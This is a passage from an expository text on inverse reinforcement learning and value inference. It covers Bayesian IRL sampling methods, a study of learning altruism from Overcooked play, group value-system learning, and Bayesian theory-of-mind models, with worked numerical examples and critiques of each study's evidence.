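(Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator of the likelihood into a constant, although it changes with $R$. Bajgar and colleagues write it out in full, as above.)

Suppose Maya's home is worth 10, $\beta$ is 1, and the park is worth either 1 or −3 to her, with equal probability. If the park is worth 1, the park route totals 10 and the street route 8.1, so she takes the street with probability 0.13. If it is worth −3, the park route totals 6 and she takes the street with probability 0.89. Seeing her take the street once raises the probability that the park is worth −3 to 0.87. If she cuts through the park the next day, that probability drops to 0.46. One odd choice lowers the learner's confidence, whereas under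 Ng and Russell's condition it would have ruled out every answer but one.

This likelihood differs from the maximum-entropy model, even though both use exponentials. For example, a person might choose between a left turn that leads to one route and a right turn that leads to two, where all three routes are equally good. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability, so the person turns right two times out of three. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the two turns have equal action values, so the person turns right half the time.

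The prior can encode knowledge about the task. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits tasks where most states have negligible reward. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir use a prior under which similar states tend to have related rewards, since whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure. They also prove that if the expert's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The algorithm's penalty $\lambda$ is therefore equivalent to a prior belief that rewards are probably near zero.

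### Why the posterior is expensive

With two hypotheses we can calculate the posterior by hand, but a real problem may have a separate unknown reward for each of a thousand states. Calculating the posterior then requires an integral over all possible rewards, which nobody can do exactly. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior by taking a random walk through the possible rewards.

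Suppose the walk for Maya's park is at −3 and the prior is uniform. The program proposes a nearby value, say −2. Her one observed choice of the street has probability 0.89 at −3 and 0.75 at −2, so the program moves to −2 with probability 0.75/0.89, or about 0.84, and otherwise stays at −3. It always accepts a move to a more probable value. Over a long walk, the time it spends at each value is proportional to that value's posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the integral cancels out.

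Each step, however, needs $Q^*$ for the proposed reward, which requires solving an MDP. We could read off Maya's two totals because she had only two routes. In a whole town, making the park more pleasant could change the best route for somebody several streets away, and therefore the action values there. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work by proposing only small changes to the reward. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, keeps the last optimal policy, checks whether it is still optimal, and repairs it if not. They tested it on simulated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using imperfect demonstrators such as an agent that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value compared with the optimal ones.

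A much larger saving comes from reversing the calculation. Going from rewards to action values requires planning, but going back takes one subtraction:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

If the park route is worth 6 to Maya and being in the park with home one step away is worth 10, the park itself must be worth 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3. ValueWalk, the program of Bajgar and colleagues, therefore takes its random walk through the action values and computes the rewards from them. They timed both programs on small grid-shaped worlds:

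| States | PolicyWalk, seconds per effective sample | ValueWalk, seconds per effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 0.71 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. ValueWalk was still slow on control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, where training took between 2 and 19 hours and the larger runs used a GPU. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that ValueWalk was unsuitable for one of the paper's two kinds of environment, and that Bayesian inference was probably the bottleneck in scaling up.

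*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) drops the random walk. Its method, QVIRL, assumes that the posterior over action values is roughly Gaussian and trains a neural network to find the best-fitting Gaussian. Except on the Atari games, each run took 2 to 15 minutes on a single CPU core, including on the spacecraft task. Learning from the raw pixels of Atari games took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on one GPU. So a job that took hours in 2024 now takes minutes on much cheaper hardware, though neither paper was designed to compare run times under identical conditions.

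An older method, AVRIL, was already fast, taking 1 to 5 minutes on the control tasks where ValueWalk took hours, but it was badly overconfident. In 100 random grid worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, while QVIRL's contained it 90% of the time. Those worlds had 64 states, few enough to check the answer against ValueWalk's samples, which can't be done for Space Invaders. The demonstrators were also computer programs that chose by softmax, and Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the correct rationality parameter. QVIRL does reduce the computation needed, but these tests provide little evidence of how well its posteriors would describe a person.

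### What the learner can do with its uncertainty

Ramachandran and Amir prove that if a learner can't gather more evidence and only wants the highest expected reward, it should average the reward functions in the posterior and plan for that average. How widely the reward functions are spread makes no difference in this case, but it matters when the learner can ask for help, or when a large mistake would do more harm than an equally large success would do good.

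Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the second case with a small grid world in which the learner knows the reward of every square except one. Its single demonstration fits both a good and a bad value for the unknown square. Starting from a corner, the learner can cut across that square to the goal or go around it. If it plans with the average reward, cutting across is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2, so it cuts across. If it plans with a reward two standard deviations below the average, cutting across is worth only 2.7, so it goes around. A learner with only a single estimate of the reward would have no reason to treat the unknown square differently from one it knew well.

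The larger experiment gives weaker evidence that cautious planning helps. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. QVIRL scored 70.8 when planning for the average reward and 66.9 when planning for the worst tenth of cases. Its score in those worst cases rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. ValueWalk, which has a more exact posterior, improved slightly more, from 59.9 to 62.1. Cautious planning depends on the extremes of the posterior, where a Gaussian approximation is likely to be least accurate.

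Learners do better when they can ask for demonstrations. In the grid worlds, the learner could choose up to 30 starting points from which to see a short demonstration, and it picked those it expected to be most informative about the reward. QVIRL learned almost as quickly this way as ValueWalk did, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. On the spacecraft task, choosing where to ask was substantially better than asking at random. This is a partial step towards the system Soares wanted, which would ask about gaps in its training examples. But such a learner can only be uncertain about rewards it is able to represent. If its description of a state leaves out something people care about, the posterior won't reveal the omission.

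### Learning altruism from two groups of players

These experiments use simulated experts with known rewards. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used IRL on human behaviour to test whether an AI agent could learn a cultural group's altruism by watching its members. They recruited 300 US residents online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivistic, so the researchers expected the Latino group to help more.

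Participants played a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in adjoining kitchens make onion soup. Each round lasted 60 seconds and each delivered soup earned 10 points. In the first round the participant had the easier kitchen, with onions close to the stove. The other cook had to walk much further and called for help when passing a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens. The participant could put an onion on the bridge, which left less time to make their own soup. Participants didn't know that the other cook was a bot.

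Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered in this round, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. Everyone then played a round in the harder kitchen, where a randomly chosen half received onions from the bot. In the third round, back in the easier kitchen, those who had received onions shared significantly more than before, and the others did not. Latino and White participants no longer differed significantly.

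Oliveira and colleagues cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Only 476 ended at the bridge. They trained a reward function on each group's traces with a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, using 18 numbers to describe the state of the game. For comparison, they trained two more reward functions, one only on traces with sharing and one only on traces without it. The table gives the learned reward for the other cook having an onion, scaled so that onions in one's own pot are worth 1.

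| Training data | Reward for the other cook having an onion |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 |
| White participants | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 |
| Sharing only | 1 |

The first transfer test used six new kitchen layouts, some of which made helping easier and some harder. In all six, the Latino-trained reward function favoured sharing over cooking more than the White-trained one did. The second test used a different game, in which the agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. Both have expenses at every step, but the first agent receives much larger wages. Over 100 steps, it repeatedly decides whether to keep its money or donate a unit. The agent with the Latino-trained reward function donated more often than the one with the White-trained function.

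That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Oliveira and colleagues specified by hand that "other agent has onion" corresponds to "other agent has the resource", and carried over the values 0.27 and 0.08. An agent that gets more reward when the other has money will tend to donate more. The test shows that a learned reward, unlike copied actions, can be reused in a new task once somebody has translated the features. No people played the donation game, so the test doesn't show that the Latino participants would have donated more.

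The gap between the two groups' rewards, 0.27 and 0.08, may partly reflect the number of men in each group. Men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group, and men shared more than women in the first round. Oliveira and colleagues report that the cultural difference remained after controlling for gender, age and politics, but they trained the agents on each group's unadjusted traces. They also give no margin of error for either reward, which a posterior would have provided.

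The study does establish that IRL can turn a modest difference in average behaviour into a readable difference between two reward functions. But one low-stakes game, in which participants received the same pay however many soups they delivered, isn't enough evidence to call that difference a cultural value. A cultural value should also be fairly stable, and a minute with a helpful bot was enough to change how much people shared. Oliveira and colleagues mention the further difficulty that Maasai men played a standard economic trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The researchers suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game themselves. If people's choices didn't match the agents' predictions, the agents would have learned how each group plays Overcooked but not its wider values.

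## Learning several values and the value systems of a group

The Overcooked study looked for a single value, altruism, and gave everyone in an ethnic group the same reward function. Most decisions involve several values, and members of one group often disagree about which matters most. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the wider task value inference and divide it into three steps:

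1. Value identification finds the values that are relevant to the decision at hand.
2. Value system estimation works out how each person prioritises those values.
3. Value system aggregation combines the individual value systems into one or more for the whole group.

General lists of values such as Schwartz's are of limited help with the first step, because many of the values on them are irrelevant to a particular decision. Priorities also change with the situation, so somebody who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. For the second step, surveys tend to produce hypothetical answers that don't match what people do, while actions alone don't directly show the values behind them. Liscio and colleagues therefore want to use people's stated reasons as well as their actions. They cite a green energy survey in which researchers gave priority to the values that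 respondents mentioned when explaining their choices.

The third step depends on what counts as a fair compromise. Suppose three colleagues share a car and give efficiency weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, with the rest of each person's weight on sustainability. The consensus closest to the majority is 0.2, which takes no account of the third colleague's weights. An egalitarian consensus minimises the largest distance from any one person, which gives 0.55, a view that none of them holds. It is also easier to manipulate: if the third colleague claims a weight of 1, the egalitarian consensus moves to 0.6, while the majority consensus stays at 0.2. Where people fall into clusters, Liscio and colleagues recommend computing several consensus value systems, which here would be 0.2 and 0.9.

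They also argue that no algorithm can carry out the three steps from behavioural data alone. People find it hard to reason about their values, are often unaware of them, and can often express them only in concrete situations. So software should ask people about particular choices and help them deliberate with others. In their example, policy makers run an online consultation about COVID-19 rules, and the system estimates that one participant, Amber, has quite different priorities from the group. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the group. Her software agent investigates by asking, for instance, why she voted for a certain proposal.

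This is a position paper with no experiments. Its argument is weaker for values that people can't articulate, because these may still show in what people do, and inverse reinforcement learning is designed to infer such values from behaviour. The argument is much stronger for values that people form or revise while reflecting, since no record of their past behaviour could contain these.

### Why demonstrations don't teach what a value means

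Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the relevant values are already known and divide the remaining problem into two learning tasks. The first is to learn the grounding, which scores each trajectory on each value. The second is to learn the weights that a particular agent puts on those scores.

Demonstrations could in principle be used for the first task. An expert would show the most sustainable behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning would find a reward that explains it. But if the expert always picks *a* from three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, any reward that ranks *a* highest fits perfectly, whether it ranks *b* above *c* or *c* above *b*.

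The order of the other options matters because people with several values often choose an option that isn't the best by any of them. If *a* is the most sustainable route but takes all day, most drivers will choose between *b* and *c*. A learner that has seen only the most sustainable route can't tell how much sustainability a driver gives up by choosing *b*.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore have experts compare pairs of trajectories by one value at a time. Their method requires the size of the difference between two trajectories, so each comparison is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, calculated from the two scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the driving example, the city route scores 0.3 higher than the highway on efficiency, so $y=1/(1+e^{-0.3})$, or 0.574. On sustainability it scores 0.8 lower, so $y$ is 0.310. They then train a neural network, adjusting its reward for each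 state and action until the $y$ calculated from its rewards matches the experts' $y$ for each comparison.

The formula usually gives the probability of a choice, but here it only records the difference between two scores. The learner can recover that difference exactly, since $\ln(0.574/0.426)$ is 0.3. If comparisons link all the trajectories in a chain, the differences determine every score up to a constant. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, and neither does multiplying the scores by a positive factor, provided the factor is the same for every value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a grounding learned to this standard ranks the compared trajectories correctly for any linear weights. They also prove that if a value's reward is a weighted sum of $p$ features, $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it.

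Few people could put a number like 0.574 on how much better one route is than another. The researchers suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a fixed scale and calculating $y$ from the ratings. This could bring back the problem of units. If raters use the full range from 1 to 5 for both values, the best and worst routes will be four points apart on each, even if they differ far more in fuel than in time. The weights learned afterwards could compensate, so predictions need not suffer, but the weights would no longer give the rate at which a driver trades minutes for litres.

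### From the scores to one agent's weights

Demonstrations are enough for the second task, because the learner already has every trajectory's scores and only has to find how to weight them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a version of maximum-entropy IRL that adjusts the weights until the resulting policy takes each action in each state as often as the agent does.

They tested both tasks in simulation. In the first environment, a firefighter in a burning high-rise can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives whatever the risk. Evacuating people from an intense fire in an unfamiliar building scores well on proximity but may score badly on professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter.

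The learner saw 10,000 comparisons for each value, drawn from a pool of 9,000 trajectories. The researchers then tested the learned scores on 1,000 new random pairs, using six different sets of weights. The learned and true scores ranked 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs the same way. In the second task, the learner estimated the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002. For a firefighter with true weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it estimated 0.401 and 0.601.

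That precision depends a lot on the set-up. The learner received the exact frequencies implied by each firefighter's policy rather than a sample of behaviour, which amounts to unlimited observation. The simulated firefighters also chose their actions by the same softmax rule that the learner assumed. The experiment shows that the algorithm finds the right weights when its assumptions hold, but a real firefighter would provide only a few dozen incidents and might not follow the softmax rule.

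The second environment is part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments. Drivers travel to a fixed destination and care about sustainability (fuel), efficiency (time) and comfort, which is lower on faster roads. The learned grounding ranked every test pair correctly, but the test was very easy. The model's three inputs were the fuel use, comfort cost and travel time of each segment, and the three values were defined as exactly those quantities, so the model only had to match each input to its value.

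The second task gave a more interesting result. The learned policies reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers with no error, yet some of the weights were clearly wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
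| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so the learner can move weight between efficiency and sustainability without changing the best route. The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the learner gives it a weight of 0.148. She would take an equally comfortable route that saves one unit of time and burns four more units of fuel. The learned weights give that route a net score of 0.447 − 4 × 0.148, or about −0.15, so the learner predicts that she would refuse it.

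The error hardly matters for a navigation app that only works in this part of Shanghai, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the driver values or to predict her choices in a city where the fast roads waste fuel.

### Measuring how well a few value systems describe many people

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* models a group as clusters of agents. The clusters share a grounding, but each has its own weights, and the learner must also work out which agents belong to which cluster. It shows each agent pairs of trajectories and asks which one the agent prefers overall and which is better on each value separately. Agents may also say that they are indifferent, and they no longer have to say how much better one trajectory is.

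Three measures describe the quality of the result, and all use $d$, the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. Let $J$ be the set of agents and $\beta(j)$ the cluster that contains agent $j$.

Coherence measures how well the learned meaning of a value matches the agents' own understanding of it:

$$\text{coherence}(v)=1-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}d_j\big(\preccurlyeq_v,\preccurlyeq_{v,j}\big)$$

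Here $\preccurlyeq_v$ is the learned ranking by value $v$, $\preccurlyeq_{v,j}$ is agent $j$'s own ranking by that value, and the subscript on $d_j$ means that the learner uses the pairs agent $j$ has compared. Representativeness does the same for overall preferences, comparing each agent's ranking with its cluster's:

$$\text{representativeness}=1-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}d_j\big(\preccurlyeq^{\beta(j)},\preccurlyeq^{j}\big)$$

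Conciseness measures how different the clusters are from each other, and it depends on the two most similar ones:

$$\text{conciseness}=\min_{l\neq l'}d\big(\preccurlyeq^{l},\preccurlyeq^{l'}\big)$$

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each compared ten pairs of routes. Ana and Ben are in the same cluster, and its ranking contradicts none of Ana's answers and one of Ben's. The ranking for Carla's cluster contradicts two of her answers. Representativeness is then 1 − (0 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.9. If the two clusters' rankings differ on three pairs in ten, conciseness is 0.3.

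The two measures pull in opposite directions, because giving everyone a separate cluster improves the fit but produces clusters that hardly differ. The researchers combine them into one score, adapted from a standard clustering measure called the Ray-Turi index, for which lower is better:

$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}$$

In the example, the score equals 0.1/1.3, or about 0.08. The score strongly favours representativeness, because conciseness can at most halve it and a perfect fit scores zero however many redundant clusters it uses. To avoid splitting the group too finely, the algorithm therefore also needs a maximum number of clusters and a rule that merges any two whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

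### The group algorithm, step by step

The algorithm, SVSL-P, works as follows:

1. It starts from a fixed set of comparisons and fits a first version of the grounding, the clusters and their weights. It continues until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85.
2. It acts in the environment, using the current policy for a randomly chosen cluster, and stores what happens.
3. At regular intervals, it picks pairs of trajectories from this store and asks a random selection of agents to compare them.
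4. It assigns each agent to the cluster that best predicts that agent's answers. If cluster A's weights predict 41 of an agent's 50 answers and cluster B's predict 46, the agent joins B.
5. It adjusts the value rewards and the cluster weights so that they predict the answers better.
6. Throughout, it trains a policy network that takes the weights as an input, so that one network can act on behalf of any cluster. Then it returns to step 2.

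Steps 4 and 5 are a form of expectation maximisation, a standard method for fitting groups whose members aren't known in advance. In step 5, the algorithm could improve its predictions of overall preferences by distorting the meaning of a value, for example by letting "comfort" include some of what people like about speed. To discourage this, the algorithm raises the penalty for errors about a value whenever that value's coherence falls below the best level reached so far.

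The initial comparisons cover only some of what an agent could do, so a policy that maximises the learned reward may find behaviour unlike any of them, for which the reward is wrong. The new questions in step 3 are about trajectories that the policy itself produces, which gives the agents a chance to correct the reward.

### Results with simulated groups

The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL is the algorithm used in step 1, run on the fixed comparisons without asking further questions. PbMORL is an existing method that learns several rewards from preferences and asks new questions, but doesn't look for clusters. The researchers gave PbMORL evenly spaced candidate weights and assigned each agent to the candidate that fitted it best.

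The firefighter environment had 15 simulated agents, three for each of five value systems. In this version, containing a fire scores 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity, while attacking it with the right equipment scores 0.6 on professionalism and 0.7 on proximity. Based only on the immediate reward, a firefighter who puts 0.8 of the weight on professionalism and the rest on proximity would contain the fire (0.68 against 0.62), and one who puts 0.6 on professionalism would attack it (0.64 against 0.56).

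In the second environment, a car crosses a grid of roads. It can pursue achievement by reaching its destination, safety by respecting pedestrians, and comfort by avoiding bumps. There were 28 agents, two for each of 14 value systems. The table gives averages over ten runs on comparisons the researchers had held back.

| | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters** | | | |
| Representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
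| Coherence, professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Coherence, proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Conciseness | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| **Car** | | | |
| Representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Coherence, achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Coherence, safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Coherence, comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Conciseness | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

All the firefighter scores for representativeness look high, partly because the value systems rank most pairs the same way. The two most similar clusters that SVSL-P found matched on 95% of pairs. The error rates are more informative. SVSL-P got 3.2% of an average firefighter's preferences wrong and PbMORL 7.8%, a substantial improvement. For the car, the improvement is much smaller, with error rates of 9.2% for SVSL-P and 11% for PbMORL.

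SVSL-P found four clusters of firefighters in eight runs and all five in the other two. For the car it found only four to six clusters, although there were 14 value systems, so a typical cluster combined two or three of them. Some of this merging is reasonable, since different weights can lead to nearly identical rankings. But each of the 14 had its own best policy, so an agent whose value system is merged into a larger cluster gets a policy suited to other agents.

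The score of 0.748 for comfort is the most worrying number in the table. The learned ranking by comfort contradicts the agents on about a quarter of pairs, where guessing would get about half wrong. The model still predicts the agents' overall preferences with 91% accuracy, so it can predict their choices well while being unreliable about the reasons for them. A reader who relied on a large weight labelled "comfort" would be trusting a label that only partly fits.

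Predicting preferences accurately did not guarantee good policies. The researchers measured the largest loss in any weighted total when agents used the learned policies for the clusters instead of the best ones. For the firefighters, this loss was 0.17 with SVSL-P, 1.24 with PbMORL and 46.7 with SVSL. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and rewards run from −1 to 1, so SVSL's policies were very poor, even though SVSL had predicted 91.5% of preferences correctly. This is strong evidence for asking new questions during learning, because a reward function can fit the comparisons it was given and still fail when a policy is trained to maximise it.

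SVSL-P's policies were good but not perfect. In the firefighter environment, only 47% of its clusters had a policy exactly as good as the best available, and two clusters with different preferences sometimes had the same policy.

### How people would differ from the simulated agents

The researchers built the simulated agents to satisfy the model's assumptions. Each agent has fixed linear weights, so none resembles the driver who prefers a compromise route that no weights would select. Each also scores professionalism or comfort by the same formula as the others. Any shortfall in coherence must therefore be the learner's error. In a real group, a coherence of 0.75 could also mean that people disagree about what comfort is, as the two uHelp communities disagreed about fairness. A researcher couldn't distinguish learner error from disagreement by the coherence score alone.

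The simulated agents can also judge one value while ignoring the rest, so they compare the comfort of two trips using only their comfort scores. A person might well call a trip uncomfortable because it made her late. If many people answered like that, the learned comfort score would partly measure efficiency, and coherence would not reveal the problem, because the learned ranking would match people's answers.

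The number of questions is another obstacle. In the firefighter experiment, SVSL-P put 300 pairs to each of 11 of the 15 agents every 500 steps for 200,000 steps, or about 88,000 pairs per agent, with three questions about each pair. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need some 240 hours. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that real applications need fewer queries. SVSL-P does have one practical advantage over PbMORL, since it asks people only about their own preferences and what they take each value to mean, rather than about preferences under arbitrary weights.

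Liscio and colleagues would expect such questioning to make people reflect, which may change their answers. SVSL-P stores old and new answers together and fits one set of weights to them, so it would treat a change of mind as inconsistency.

People's weights also depend on context. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) proposes learning a function from a description of the context to the weights, while the grounding stays the same. Suppose a driver gives efficiency a weight of 0.8 on a business trip and 0.3 on a leisure trip. With the scores from the driving example, the driver would choose the city route for business (−1.84 against −1.92) and the highway for leisure (−1.47 against −1.94). A model with fixed weights would have to treat one of those choices as a mistake.

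The extra freedom makes overfitting easier, since a flexible model could assign a driver different values at 9:00 and 9:01. The researchers therefore propose limiting the number of contexts that can change the weights and using readable rules to link contexts to weights. They had not implemented or tested the design when they published it, but they planned to try it on real route choices.

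## Inferring beliefs and desires together

A driver who keeps to a slow road may like the scenery, or she may not know that a faster road has opened. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can't distinguish these explanations because it assumes that the agent knows its environment. If she doesn't know about the faster road, the method wrongly infers that she prefers the slow one.

Suppose Nadia walks past a side street with a café in it. She may dislike coffee, or she may not know the café is there. An observer starts with even odds on each question. A coffee is worth 3 to Nadia if she likes coffee and nothing if she doesn't, and turning into the side street costs her 1. If she doesn't know about the café, she expects only the cost. With softmax choice and a rationality parameter of 1, the four combinations come out like this:

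| Likes coffee | Knows about the café | Chance of walking past | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| No | Yes | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| No | No | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The probability that she likes coffee falls from 0.50 to 0.37. An observer who assumed she knew about the café would have put it at 0.14.

The answers to the two questions are also linked. If a friend mentions that Nadia loves coffee, the probability that she knows about the café drops from 0.37 to 0.14. An observer who estimated her tastes and her knowledge separately would miss this.

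### The joint posterior

Bayesian theory of mind is the proposal that people understand each other by doing something close to Bayesian inference. The observer has a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and uses Bayes's rule to infer both from the actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) modelled how people make this joint inference in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, which followed their 2009 paper on inverse planning.

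The observer's model rests on two principles. Under the principle of rational belief, people's beliefs fit what they have been able to see. Under the principle of rational action, people pursue their desires efficiently, given those beliefs. If $x$ is what the agent could see, $b$ her beliefs, $r$ the rewards she attaches to outcomes and $a$ her action, then

$$P(b,r\mid a,x)\ \propto\ P(a\mid b,r)\,P(b\mid x)\,P(r)$$

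If Nadia had looked straight at the café's sign, $P(b\mid x)$ would put nearly all the probability on her knowing the café was there, and the same walk would be much stronger evidence that she dislikes coffee. Evidence about what someone has seen therefore helps an observer infer her desires from her behaviour.

People learn as they go, so a longer episode needs a belief for every step:

$$P(b_{0:T},r\mid a_{1:T},x_{1:T})\ \propto\ P(r)\,P(b_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(b_t\mid b_{t-1},x_t)\,P(a_t\mid b_t,r)$$

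The agent now faces a partially observable MDP, in which she plans using a probability for each possible state of the world. The formula also assumes that desires don't affect beliefs, so it would lead to wrong inferences about someone who thinks the café must be open because she badly wants a coffee.

### Goals in mazes

The 2009 experiments of Baker and colleagues used a simpler case in which the agent sees the whole environment, so its beliefs are always correct and the observer only has to infer its goal. This version came from earlier research on infants, which had found that babies between 6 and 12 months old expect even two-dimensional shapes to move efficiently towards a goal. Given any two of the environment, the action and the goal, the babies could infer the third without needing a concept of belief.

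Adult participants watched an animated agent move through a simple maze towards one of several objects. In the model, the agent could stay put or move in eight directions. A straight step or a pause carried a penalty of 1, a diagonal step carried a penalty of $\sqrt2$, and the penalties ended when the agent reached its goal. In one experiment, participants inferred the goal while the agent was still moving. In another, they made the same judgement in retrospect, and in a third, they predicted what the agent would do next.

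One of the competing models assumed a fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed subgoals. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be heading erratically for one fixed goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter on her way somewhere else. The comparison also included a simple heuristic based on recent motion, which is the limiting case of the changing-goal model in which older movements no longer count as evidence.

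The models can disagree if, for example, the woman takes three steps to the left and then runs to a shop on the right. If the shop was her goal all along, each wrong step added two steps to her route, one out and one back. With a rationality parameter of 1, three wrong steps are only $e^{-6}$, or about 1/400, times as likely as three right ones. A change of mind is the better explanation unless it is rarer than that.

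Baker and colleagues concluded that people's judgements in these displays fit approximately rational inference, and that observers are flexible about the kind of goal they attribute. But the agents could see the whole maze, so the researchers couldn't test how people reason about someone who, like Nadia, lacks information.

### Food trucks and hidden options

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model that infers what an actor wants, believes and has seen together. In the task, a student crosses a campus to buy lunch from one of several food trucks. The trucks can move, and she can't always see which ones are there. Participants watch her path and judge her desires and beliefs.

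Suppose a woman passes a Korean food truck, walks round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. She evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese, but if Korean were her favourite she would have stopped the first time. The best explanation is that she wanted a third truck, say a Mexican one, and thought it might be behind the building. An observer can therefore infer that she likes Mexican food even though no Mexican truck appeared.

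To use invented numbers, if the Korean truck is worth 5 to her, the Mexican truck is worth 10 and the detour subtracts 2, looking is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 0.4. If the Mexican truck is worth 15, a chance above 0.2 is enough. Her detour is therefore consistent with a strong desire and little confidence that the truck is there, or with a weaker desire and more confidence. If she kept making the detour every day after the truck had been absent for weeks, that would favour the strong desire.

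*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reviews evidence that models of this type can closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, costs, habits and intelligence from behaviour.

### Effort as evidence

Effort can reveal how much someone wants a thing. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, 2016) names the idea that observers explain actions by assuming that people choose the plan with the highest utility, $U=R-C$, where $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost of getting it.

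In one task from this line of research, an astronaut walks across alien terrain to a space station and can collect care packages on the way. Participants infer how costly each type of terrain is for her and how much she wants each package. Suppose ordinary ground costs 1 per square, and she crosses six ordinary squares to avoid three purple ones. Purple ground must then cost her more than 2 per square. If she later crosses four purple squares for a package, it must be worth more than 8 to her. If she leaves the package behind, it could still be worth 8 or more, because the crossing may cost more than that. We therefore learn little about someone's desires from seeing her pass up an option until we know what it would have cost her.

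Such inferences closely resemble inverse reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues used that term alongside "inverse planning" in 2009, and Jara-Ettinger titled a 2019 paper *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*. The term fits the maze and astronaut examples well, since the observer infers rewards and costs from behaviour in a known environment. It fits the food-truck example only if we broaden inverse reinforcement learning to include inferring beliefs, which the standard algorithms take as given.

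### Having a language model write the hypotheses

In all these experiments, the modeller supplies the hypotheses. If the right explanation is missing, for example that Nadia avoids the café because her former boss works there, the modeller cannot tell this from the result. The same is true of a posterior over rewards. This is a serious objection to Bayesian theory of mind as an account of everyday life, where people constantly face new situations and nobody gives them a list of possible motives.

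Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, tried to automate the modeller's job. Their system, LIRAS, works in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turns a written description of the scene into a short program that specifies the objects, the possible actions and their effects.
2. It writes a model of the agent and decides which mental states to include. If the agent can see everything, it can leave beliefs out. Every candidate goal, belief or cost starts with the same probability.
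3. It converts each video frame into a list of objects and positions, from which the system works out the agent's actions.
4. A separate Bayesian engine calculates the posterior over the agent's mental states.

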